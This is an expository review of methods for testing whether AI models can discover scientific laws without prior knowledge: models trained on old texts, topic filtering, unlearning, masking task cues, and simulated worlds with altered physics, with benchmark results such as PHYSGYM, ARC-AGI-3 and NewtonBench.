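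The model would also need to have read what Einstein could read. Much of the relevant work was in German, and the mathematics of curved space was partly in French and Italian. The largest models trained only on text from before a cutoff date have used mainly or entirely English text, so they would probably lack some of the knowledge that the test allows and depends on.

### Larger models and the modern twin

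The best-known of these larger models is Talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its developers also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The team's download page, *talkie 13b* (talkie-lm), presents the twin as a control for comparing the two kinds of training data.

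Comparing Talkie with its twin makes a low score easier to interpret. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but about half the gap disappeared when the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models did similarly well on basic language and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

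Another experiment tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. The models saw a few Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each new problem. They did much worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, Talkie was given a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the function that reverses the shift by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

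Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It could also be a lucky edit, since a model with 100 attempts can try many small changes. A better test would require the inverses of several functions, including some that need more than one change, and measure how often the first attempt is right.

### Measuring what leaked through the cutoff

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and measures how well several dated-corpus models keep to their cutoffs. The team trained the model, which has 7.24 billion weights, on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Nearly 98% of the tokens came from books in Harvard's library. The team removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits, and built the model's vocabulary from the old texts alone.

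One of their measures is how surprising a model finds descriptions of historical events:

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) ÷ length of the description in bytes

For the dated-corpus models, average surprise starts to rise around the cutoff and stays higher for later events. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stays roughly flat. This is good evidence that the cutoffs had an effect, but an average over many events could easily hide a leak of one discovery.

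The team therefore also asked the models about 1,744 events. In the table, an answer counts if it adds something correct to the description in the question, even if the date is wrong. The science column shows scores on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC.

| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Science questions | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
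| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

TimeCapsuleLLM showed no knowledge of later events, but this means little because it showed almost none of earlier events either. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives a fairer comparison. The result is about 1.7% for Talkie and 3.0% for TypewriterLM, so Talkie may be less contaminated by later text relative to how much it can recall. These figures are rough because the last column represents only about nine events for Talkie and seven for TypewriterLM, and a model can sometimes get a detail right by guessing.

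Even a small amount of misdated text can matter a great deal if it describes the discovery being tested. If 0.01% of TypewriterLM's corpus were misdated, that would be 5.4 million tokens, or about 50 books of 100,000 tokens each, and one of them could be a physics textbook. Before giving the test, a designer should ask the model directly about the discovery and search the corpus for names it was given later.

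### Misdated scans and modern assistants

Luo and colleagues traced the source of two of TypewriterLM's leaks, which concerned the foundation of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year its first volume appeared, so a series that began before 1913 could bring decades of later volumes into the corpus. This error is especially dangerous for a physics test because scientific journals are also long-running series.

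Talkie's developers used an automatic filter for anachronisms, but the model's output still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, listed laws from his New Deal, and included some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The developers list faulty dates, and modern introductions and footnotes in old books, as likely sources of this later information. They describe models trained on dated corpora as free of contamination "by construction", but that can be true only if the corpus has no such errors.

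Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on old texts transcribed from scans by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems, which use AI models that read images, make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts. Using them to get cleaner text may therefore introduce knowledge that the cutoff was meant to exclude.

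Excluded concepts can also enter when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, and developers usually use examples from people or other models to teach it to answer questions. Talkie's developers began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one current Claude model to grade its answers and another to produce practice conversations. After this training, an earlier, smaller version of Talkie wrote in the style of internet lists.

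TypewriterLM's training examples followed a stricter rule. Each answer could contain only words from a particular old passage, plus common function words such as "the". Modern models wrote or screened some of the questions, so they may still have influenced what was asked. The rule also didn't guarantee a clean model, because the base model had already been trained on the misdated journals.

A failure by one of these models is also hard to interpret. If Talkie failed to derive general relativity, the most likely explanation would be that it isn't good enough at physics in general. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with about a third as many weights, gets 77.4% on the same school science questions. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far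 weaker than current ones, and the supply of text from 1911 is fixed.

A cheaper version uses a model's existing training cutoff, so it requires no new training run. *InquiTree* (2026) tests current AI agents on research problems from papers published before and after their training cutoffs, and finds that they do worse on the later ones. However, a paper's publication date only approximates when its ideas became available, and the later papers may be harder. The agents have also been trained on earlier science, so the method can't test whether they could have discovered gravity, only whether they can find more recent results.

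### Filtering out a topic

Topic filtering avoids the shortage of old text, because the developer can keep all modern text that doesn't concern the target concept. To remove gravity, a developer could delete every document that contains the word or a related name such as "Newton's law". A second filter, usually another model, could then look for documents that describe gravity in other words.

Even a very good filter misses many documents in a large corpus. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and one in a thousand explains gravity. A filter that removes 99% of those million documents would still leave 10,000.

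A model can also learn about gravity from documents that never explain it. Stories, recipes and shipping records mention weight, and almanacs list orbits. A gunnery table is enough to work out g, the strength of gravity. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees travels a distance equal to its speed squared divided by g. If a shell fired at 100 metres per second lands 1,020 metres away, g is 10,000 ÷ 1,020, or about 9.8 metres per second squared.

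A table of planets' orbital radii and periods implies the inverse-square law of gravity, even if the word "gravity" appears nowhere in the corpus. A planet moving in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²r/T². By Kepler's third law, T² is proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r².

Whether the table counts as a leak depends on the claim being tested. Newton had Kepler's laws, so a designer who wants to know if a model can repeat his step should leave the table in. If the model is meant to discover gravity from experiments in a simulated world, the designer must remove it. A filter that removes only the table still leaves clues, but removing text about weight as well would damage the model's grasp of ordinary life, because so much everyday writing depends on the concept. The model could then fail for reasons unrelated to discovery.

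The other objection is the amount of computation required. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) considered removing well-known algorithms from the training data and training a clean model, but judged the computation prohibitive. Doing this for 20 targets certainly takes a lot of computation, but it is feasible for a single topic and a fairly small model. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove material about biological threats, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They aimed to make the models safer, so they didn't test whether the models could rediscover the removed material.

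### Making a finished model forget

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed removing a known result from a finished model and asking it to derive the result again. "Ablation" means removing a part of a system to see what it contributed. His paper contains no experiments, but it gives a procedure:

1. Choose a result T that software can check, such as a theorem or an algorithm.
2. List its "forget-closure": statements and proofs of T, paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it, and indirect chains of reasoning from which it follows.
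3. Unlearn everything on the list.
4. Look for remaining traces with reworded questions, with tests of the model's internal activity, and by checking whether a little retraining brings the knowledge back.
5. Give the model only the permitted axioms and tools, and ask for T.

The list in the second step has no natural end. A theorem follows from the axioms of its subject, so a designer who removed everything that leads to the theorem would also have to remove the axioms, leaving the model nothing to derive it from. Yang avoids this by permitting the axioms, but someone still has to decide which intermediate steps the model may keep. Keeping the last step before the theorem would make the test trivial.

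Zhao and colleagues carried out a version of the experiment on 20 algorithms and three fairly small models. For each algorithm they adjusted a model's weights to reduce

total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retention loss

The forgetting loss is lower when the model reveals less about the target, the retention loss is lower when the model keeps more of its other abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The main stage of training rewarded an answer if another AI model judged it readable and found nothing in it about the target.

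The altered models then had to write a program that solved a problem so quickly that it would need the missing algorithm. Each model could run code and, after each failure, received comments from a copy of itself. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm at each of three levels of help. The table shows how often two of the models succeeded.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, no hint | With step-by-step hints | Gemma-4-12B, no hint | With step-by-step hints |
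|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman (compact codes) | 93.8% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 55.5% | 85.9% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (searching text) | 0.0% | 56.2% | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| Strassen (multiplying grids of numbers) | 0.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| Average of all 20 | 30.1% | 72.5% | 35.2% | 73.2% |

Before unlearning, these two models could solve almost all the problems. Afterwards, none of the three models found 9 of the 20 algorithms without hints. They mostly recovered the simpler ones.

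The successes are weaker evidence of discovery than they look. Of the Qwen3-4B-Thinking answers that the researchers checked, 28% still contained some information about Dijkstra's algorithm. Zhao and colleagues also removed only one algorithm at a time, so the model without Dijkstra's presumably still had Prim's, which builds a network in nearly the same way. The task also stated how fast the solution should be, which indicated that such an algorithm existed, something Dijkstra had to find out for himself.

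For these reasons, Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent without the knowledge. That is reasonable if leftover knowledge is the only source of error, but unlearning can also damage a model's other abilities, which could lower the rate. After Gemma unlearned an algorithm for reversing the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in file compression, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6%, and it never recovered the algorithm without hints. Damage can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking also failed to recover the algorithm without hints, although its mathematics score fell only from 81.3% to 78.9%. With step-by-step hints, it succeeded every time.

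A model may also have learned to avoid mentioning the algorithm instead of forgetting it. The training rewarded the model for not mentioning the algorithm, and the later check for forgetting tested for much the same behavior. Zhao and colleagues left the programming problems out of the unlearning data to reduce this risk, and the hints did restore much of the models' performance. They still acknowledge that an unlearned model may differ from one that never saw the algorithm. Comparing a small model that unlearned the algorithm with one trained without it would show how large the difference is.

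Another experiment changed no weights and only prevented four models from writing words connected with the algorithm's name. Success rates fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. The models seem to use the name to retrieve the method.

### Blank about one theory

A model with any of these gaps still has the concepts it learned from the rest of its reading. GPT-1900 has no concept of a photon, but it has concepts of objects, causes and numbers, along with calculus, Newton's mechanics and the idea that a theory should fit the evidence. It also has knowledge of method, which many designers would allow. Deriving Einstein's formula from the photoelectric measurements would be good evidence that it could find a new law, and perhaps form a new concept, with the help of nineteenth-century physics. It wouldn't show that the model could work out from raw experience that the world contains objects.

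An earlier training cutoff wouldn't keep concepts such as object, cause and number out of a language model, because people wrote about falling stones and counted sheep long before they had any physics. Filtering wouldn't either, because removing every text that assumes objects persist, or that one event can cause another, would leave almost nothing to train on. Unlearning starts with a model trained on those same texts, and nobody could list every sentence that depends on the idea of an object.

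## Hiding names, instructions and familiar appearances

An evaluator who can't retrain a model can still mask the task by changing how it looks but not its rules. Masking is much faster than training a language model from scratch without a topic, since renaming a variable takes seconds. But the model keeps everything it has learned, so the evaluator has to work out how much of that knowledge can still help it with the masked task.

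### What each layer reveals

A task usually comes with several layers of information on top of the measurements. For a simulated pendulum, they might look like this:

| Layer | Unmasked version | What a trained agent can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the setting | "A small weight swings on a light string" | The name of the standard problem, and so its formula |
| Variable meanings | "Distance from the pivot to the weight" | Which quantities are likely to matter |
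| Variable names | L, g, T | The same, if it knows the usual symbols |
| Units | Metres, metres per second squared, seconds | The form of the law |
| Appearance | A picture of a weight on a string | What the objects are and how they will probably move |
| Instructions and goal | "Find how the period depends on the length" | Which quantity to explain, and that a relation exists |

Units are easy to overlook, but they can reveal nearly the whole law. Suppose the designer has hidden everything except that one quantity, in seconds, depends on two others, in metres and in metres per second squared. If the law is a product of powers, it has the form

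period = C × length^a × gravity^b

and both sides must have the same units. Metres appear to the power a + b on the right and don't appear on the left, so a + b = 0. Seconds appear to the power −2b on the right and 1 on the left, so b = −1/2 and a = 1/2. The period is therefore C × √(length ÷ gravity), and timing a single swing gives C, about 6.28. The agent has found the square root without ever changing the length. It could also dismiss the mass of the weight, because no other quantity has kilograms to cancel.

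A variable's values can reveal what it represents even after the designer has renamed it. If var_2 starts at 9.81, a model trained on any physics will associate it with gravity. If the simulator rejects negative values of var_3, it might be a mass or a length. The designer can disguise the 9.81 by choosing an arbitrary scale on which the Earth's gravity is, say, 37. Disguising the limits on a variable is harder, because they are often part of the physics.

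### Removing the words one layer at a time

Chen and colleagues designed *PHYSGYM* to measure what the verbal layers contribute. Its 97 problems come from an existing collection of physics questions, and each has a known equation that runs in a simulator. Each turn, the agent proposes input values, states its current formula and decides whether to submit it for checking. The agent can run up to 100 experiments. A problem counts as solved if the algebra package SymPy or another language model finds the formula equivalent to the correct one.

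At level 1, the agent sees the description of the setting, the meanings of the variables and their usual symbols. Level 2 replaces the description with the words "Unknown context". Level 3 also removes the variables' meanings, and level 4 changes their symbols to var_1, var_2 and so on. The table gives success rates and the average number of experiments in successful runs.

| Model | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
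|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success | 66.0% | 49.5% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| | Experiments | 10.6 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| o4-mini | Success | 62.9% | 41.2% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| | Experiments | 7.2 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Success | 22.7% | 20.6% | 21.6% | 12.4% |
| | Experiments | 7.5 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 10.9 |

Gemini solved 64 problems with everything disclosed and 30 with everything masked. Its score and o4-mini's fell most when the description of the setting was removed, by 16 and 21 problems respectively. They fell by only 5 and 4 when the symbols were changed in the last step. Claude did about equally well at the first three levels and then solved 9 fewer problems when the symbols were changed, so it seems to have relied more on letters such as m and v than on explanations. Claude also had a limit of 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for the other two,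 and didn't run as a reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't reliably show which company's model is better at discovery.

Being unable to recall formulas explains only part of the drop in score. At level 1, an agent can in principle derive the answer from the description without experiments, for instance by applying conservation of energy to a machine it has never seen. This takes more than recall, but it still relies on physics the agent already knew, so a blank-slate test has to exclude it too.

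Gemini and o4-mini did more experiments as they lost information, as a sensible investigator would. The averages probably understate this increase, because they cover different problems at each level and the ones the models solved at level 4 were probably easier. On problems with ten or more variables, for example, neither model succeeded beyond the first level. Claude's average for level 4 comes from only 12 problems, so its slight fall may mean nothing.

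The models also solved some problems at level 3 or 4 that they failed at level 1 or 2. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models don't use prior knowledge consistently. An agent that recognises a familiar problem from its description might write down the usual formula and miss what is different about this version. Some of these results could also be luck, because the models' answers vary from run to run.

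All three models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better at every level. The comparison between levels is the useful part of the design, and an evaluator can repeat it with any model that reads text.

### How much people lose without familiar pictures

Replacing "length" with var_1 leaves the numbers unchanged, so all four levels of *PHYSGYM* would be equally hard for a program that used only the numbers. Pictures are harder to mask cleanly. If players slow down after a designer covers the screen in strange textures, they may be unable to use their prior knowledge, or the new screen may be harder to read.

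Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in people in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple browser game in which a character has to carry a key to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink enemy. They then redrew the game to remove one kind of visual knowledge at a time, keeping the layout, reward and shortest route the same. They also made a few versions with altered controls or orientation. Each version had 120 new players, who knew to use the arrow keys but didn't know the goal.

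| Version | What players could no longer rely on | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing removed | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need alternating key presses | How to climb a ladder | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of pictures | What the objects are | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | Where the character can stand or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
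| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | What the objects are, with false clues added | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Misleading empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | That similar things behave alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | Which things are objects at all | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues masked together | All of the above except ladder technique | 20 minutes | 40 |

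Turning the screen through 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, raised the average to about 3 minutes. So did reversing the arrow keys.

People therefore took about eleven times as long without their visual knowledge. The true slowdown may be larger, because many players gave up on the fully masked version and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep others going. These players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

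The most general knowledge helped players most. They took 2.5 minutes longer when they couldn't tell a key from a spike, but 5.9 minutes longer when they couldn't tell which things were objects. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. Players in the plain-block version could still see a few blocks that stood out from the background and try them. A designer who removes only the pictures of keys and doors from a test therefore leaves in the more useful clue, which is how to tell objects from background.

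Dubey and colleagues tested whether the redrawn screens were harder in themselves by training a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with the same kinds of changes. The agent started with no knowledge of keys, ladders or objects. Removing the pictures' meanings, hiding the objects and disguising the empty space did not significantly affect its performance, so those changes probably slowed people down by keeping them from using what they already knew.

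The agent took almost twice as long when no two platforms looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional layers, which treat similar-looking things in similar ways. The control agent had one of the priors the experiment was meant to remove, so we can't use it to tell whether the screen was inherently harder. The control is also a little weak in general, because its results are averaged over five successful runs on a game much simpler than the one people played.

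Prior knowledge didn't always help the players. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark removes words, instructions and familiar pictures together. An agent has only the permitted core knowledge and a grid of coloured cells to work from. It can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on any cell. The designers also keep the games' titles secret and give each game a four-character code, such as ls20, because a title might hint at what to do.

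*ARC-AGI-3* also tries to stop agents from using one game to solve another. Its practical test is whether a single program that solves two games can be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games are probably too alike.

The agent still gets some information. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", so the agent knows that the world has a winning state and that its designers meant players to reach it. The first level is deliberately easy and works as a wordless tutorial. These concessions are reasonable, since an agent that does not know it has a goal might never start, but they still count as information the designer supplied.

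A well-known benchmark's format can also identify it, even when the prompt leaves out its name. Models received the earlier ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, the prompt didn't mention ARC or the colour code, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. The Foundation infers that the model's training included a lot of ARC data.

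### The human baseline

The benchmark compares an agent with people who also start without instructions. For each level that the agent completes,

score = (actions by the median person who completed the level ÷ actions by the agent)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. Later levels count for more. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%. With the cut-off at five times the human number of actions, the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. A score well below 4% therefore means that the agent failed most of the levels, rather than completing them slowly.

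The human players were members of the general public who played in a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42%, ended with every level complete. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The baseline for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck there, so an agent with a perfect score has matched the people who succeeded rather than the typical player.

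### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on its semi-private games, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two harnesses differ in what they preserve between turns. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. The table shows some of the results for different amounts of reasoning.

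| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are each harness's best, and they come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them ranges from about 36 to about 80 points. Astra scored higher with no extra reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first.

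OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that Sol completed all six levels of one game when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

These results are easy to compare incorrectly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

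Which harness suits a blank-slate test depends on whether the designer wants to test memory. An agent may work out a rule on the first level but forget it by the fourth, and with the Standard harness that failure of memory counts against it. ARC Prize defends this by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with such a simple interface, and that every model faces the same conditions. But the human players could remember earlier levels without writing anything down. The second harness seems fairer for testing only whether Astra can infer the rules, provided that it preserves only what the model has seen and thought.

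Results from custom harnesses are harder to interpret because the harness may contain people's advice about the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho at 100% on the public games, but ARC Prize doesn't normally verify these entries, and developers can study the public games beforehand. Strands Agents, a vendor of agent-building software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, but how meaningful that figure is depends on which games it covers and what the harness contains.

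Astra's high score is good evidence that it can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. With the second harness and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The score is much weaker evidence that Astra started with only the permitted priors. A model can need few actions because it learns quickly from each one or because it starts with good guesses, and the action count doesn't distinguish between these explanations. ARC Prize has also published the 25 public games and hundreds of recordings of people playing them, so later models may have trained on similar material, although the semi-private games are deliberately different.

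### Known forms survive masking

Players of these games still recognise familiar things. The agents that likened unnamed games to Lights Out and peg solitaire had no titles or instructions and relied only on how the pieces behaved. Liu and colleagues describe a person playing a maze-like game who identified a green end point as the goal by the 14th action and reached it on the 23rd. Anyone who has seen a maze before can recognise its end point without a colour code.

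The language-model agents also seem to have started with more guesses than people did. Exploration without any particular hypothesis made up 40.6% of people's information-gathering, compared with 10.7% of the agents'. The real difference may be smaller, because another 35.5% of the agents' information-gathering fell into a mixed category that almost never applied to people.

A numerical example shows why removing labels can't prevent this. Suppose that an agent receives three pairs of readings with no names, units or description: (1, 100), (2, 25) and (4, 6.25). Each time the first number doubles, the second falls to a quarter. A model that knows an inverse-square law will recognise one here:

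second = 100 ÷ first²

As with the pendulum timings, other formulas fit too. An agent that preferred polynomials could choose

second = 100 − 75 × (first − 1) + 21.875 × (first − 1) × (first − 2)

If the first number rises to 8, the inverse-square law predicts a reading of about 1.6 and the polynomial predicts about 494. The model that answers 1.6 has relied on a preference it already had, and it happens to be right because the designer took the law from real physics.

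A model that recognises the form of a law can also recover some of the information removed with its name. Gravity, electric force and the brightness of a small lamp all fall with the square of the distance. A model could therefore guess that the first number is a distance and that a second, identical source in the same place would double the reading, without having observed either.

However, a correct formula doesn't prove that the agent remembered it. BACON's rules contain no physical laws, yet the program would find this one in two steps. The second number falls as the first rises, so the program multiplies them and gets 100, 50 and 25. This product also falls as the first number rises, so the program multiplies the product by the first number and gets 100 each time.

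The designer could try to disguise the form by changing the instrument's scale. If the first reading becomes three times its old value plus five, the agent gets (8, 100), (11, 25) and (17, 6.25). The physics hasn't changed, but the first readings no longer double, and BACON's second product comes out as 6,400, 3,025 and about 1,806 instead of a constant. To test for an inverse-square law, a model can still take 1 divided by the square root of each second reading. The results are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which fall on a straight line when plotted against 8, 11 and 17.

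This disguise would therefore stop a simple general method from working but barely slow an agent that knows which forms to try. More masking can even increase the advantage of pre-training. To remove that advantage, a designer has to change the law itself.

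## Changing the laws of the world

An agent in a world with an altered law keeps everything it has learned, but the law it learned no longer holds, so it has to find the new one from its measurements.

### Building the world

1. Choose a real law and decide how to depart from it.
2. Simulate the new law, and check that the real one fails on the simulated data.
3. Let the agent run experiments within a budget.
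4. Ask for the law, and test it on cases the agent hasn't seen.
5. Keep some of the worlds private, so that later models can't train on them.

The second step's check is needed because a small change can leave the remembered law accurate enough to pass. If gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.01 instead of 2, using the remembered law to predict the force at four metres from the force at one metre would give an error of only 1.4%, which measurement error could easily hide. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built pairs of worlds, one with a published law and one with an altered version. They tested each world's equation on data from its partner, and every equation failed.

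Changing a law can also make its units inconsistent. If gravity falls with the cube of distance, the units on the two sides of the equation match only if the gravitational constant's units gain an extra factor of metres. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, make this adjustment for every law they alter, which is why each of their laws contains at least one physical constant. The altered laws are physically coherent, but a designer shouldn't tell the agent the constant's new units, because the agent could work out the cube from them, much as it could work out the pendulum's square root.

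A world with unchanged laws is also useful, because an agent that expects a change may report one that isn't there. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a control scene with ordinary physics, in which the agent finds three movable balls and a grey tile that does nothing. Each of the next 14 scenes changes one law.

### How far to depart from real physics

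A simulated world can depart from real physics in many ways, from a changed number in a law to an added object that the agent can't see. Several of the examples below come from *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith et al., 2026), a benchmark of simulated moving particles.

| Departure | Example | What the agent can still reuse |
|---|---|---|
| New constant | Gravity is 5.2 metres per second squared | The whole formula |
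| New exponent | Force falls with the cube of distance | The idea that force falls as a power of distance |
| New functional form | Force also shrinks exponentially with distance | The idea that force depends only on distance |
| Dependence on time or direction | Attraction regularly turns into repulsion, or everything drifts one way | The idea that particles attract each other |
| Hidden contents | Invisible particles, or an extra dimension | Possibly the force law, but not the list of what exists |

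Giving a law a new constant barely changes it, and Zheng and colleagues ignore the values of constants when they judge whether an agent has found the right equation.

An agent may already have read about an altered law. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a world in which force equals mass times velocity, not mass times acceleration. A steady push gives a steady speed, and an object released from a moving hand drops straight down. This is quite close to Aristotle's account of motion, which many books describe when they explain what Galileo and Newton corrected. The model has to infer the rules from 12 written observations without using words such as "mass", "inertia" or "Newton", but it can still draw on what it knows about older theories. The observations also aren't raw experience, because a person wrote them.

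### Screened gravity

Suppose an agent can measure the force between two bodies at any distance r, and the designer has replaced the inverse-square law with

F = e^(−r/2) ÷ r²

in units that make the masses and the gravitational constant equal to 1. The factor e^(−r/2), where e is about 2.718, shrinks as the distance grows, so the force fades faster than ordinary gravity. Physicists call such a force screened.

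The agent measures at r = 1 and r = 4 and gets 0.6065 and 0.00846. Under an inverse-square law, the second reading would have been a sixteenth of the first, or 0.0379, so the agent can rule that law out at once. The easiest repair is to keep a power law and change the exponent:

exponent = log(0.6065 ÷ 0.00846) ÷ log(4) ≈ 3.08

The new law, F = 0.6065 ÷ r^3.08, fits both readings but is wrong. Whether the agent discovers this depends on where it measures next.

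| Distance | True force | Force from the power law | Error of the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6065 | 0.6065 | None |
| 1.1 | 0.477 | 0.452 | 5% too low |
| 2 | 0.0920 | 0.0716 | 22% too low |
| 4 | 0.00846 | 0.00846 | None |
| 8 | 0.00029 | 0.0010 | 3.5 times too high |

A fairly crude instrument can reveal the power law at r = 2, but at r = 1.1 it takes a much better one. Whether r = 8 is useful depends on the kind of measurement error. If the error is always 5% of the reading, r = 8 is the best choice in the table. If the instrument can be off by 0.002 at any distance, r = 8 is useless, because the two laws differ by only 0.0007 there, compared with 0.02 at r = 2.

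After rejecting the power law, the agent needs a replacement. Multiplying the true forces at r = 1, 2 and 4 by r² gives 0.607, 0.368 and 0.135. Their natural logarithms are −0.5, −1 and −2, which fall on a straight line when plotted against distance, indicating exponential decay.

BACON, the program that found Kepler's third law by taking ratios and products, would get stuck here. It would keep multiplying the force by the distance, and the values of its third product would be 0.61, 0.74 and 0.54, which are neither constant nor steadily rising or falling. An agent that has read about screened forces in nuclear physics would know to try an exponential. So pre-training can help in an altered world even when it leads the agent to expect the wrong law.

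One *DiscoverPhysics* world has a two-dimensional version of a screened force. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, made much the same mistake in that world as the agent in the example. It submitted a power law with an exponent of 1.5 and didn't mention that the force decays exponentially.

### Altered textbook laws

Zheng and colleagues built NewtonBench from 12 well-known laws in 12 areas of physics. They represented each equation as a tree of operations and numbers, then changed parts of the tree, for example by replacing an addition with a multiplication or a square with a cube. They made one or two changes to create an easy law, one or two more to create a medium law, and another one or two to create a hard law.

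This produced 108 altered laws. Each appears in three settings (alone, in a simple system and in a complex system), which makes 324 tasks. In a system, the unknown law is one of several equations that feed into each other, and the agent sees only the final outputs. The prompt supplies the other equations, which the agent must use to isolate the unknown one.

GPT-5 did best of the 11 models tested, with an average of 75.9%. The table shows how often it found the right equation.

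| | Easy law | Medium law | Hard law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law by itself | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
| Complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

When GPT-5 could observe the law directly, extra changes to it made little difference. Placing the law inside a larger system lowered the score far more, so the low score when the two were combined probably reflects trouble separating several equations more than a tendency to stick with a familiar one. But all 324 tasks use altered laws, so these scores don't show how much better GPT-5 would have done with the originals.

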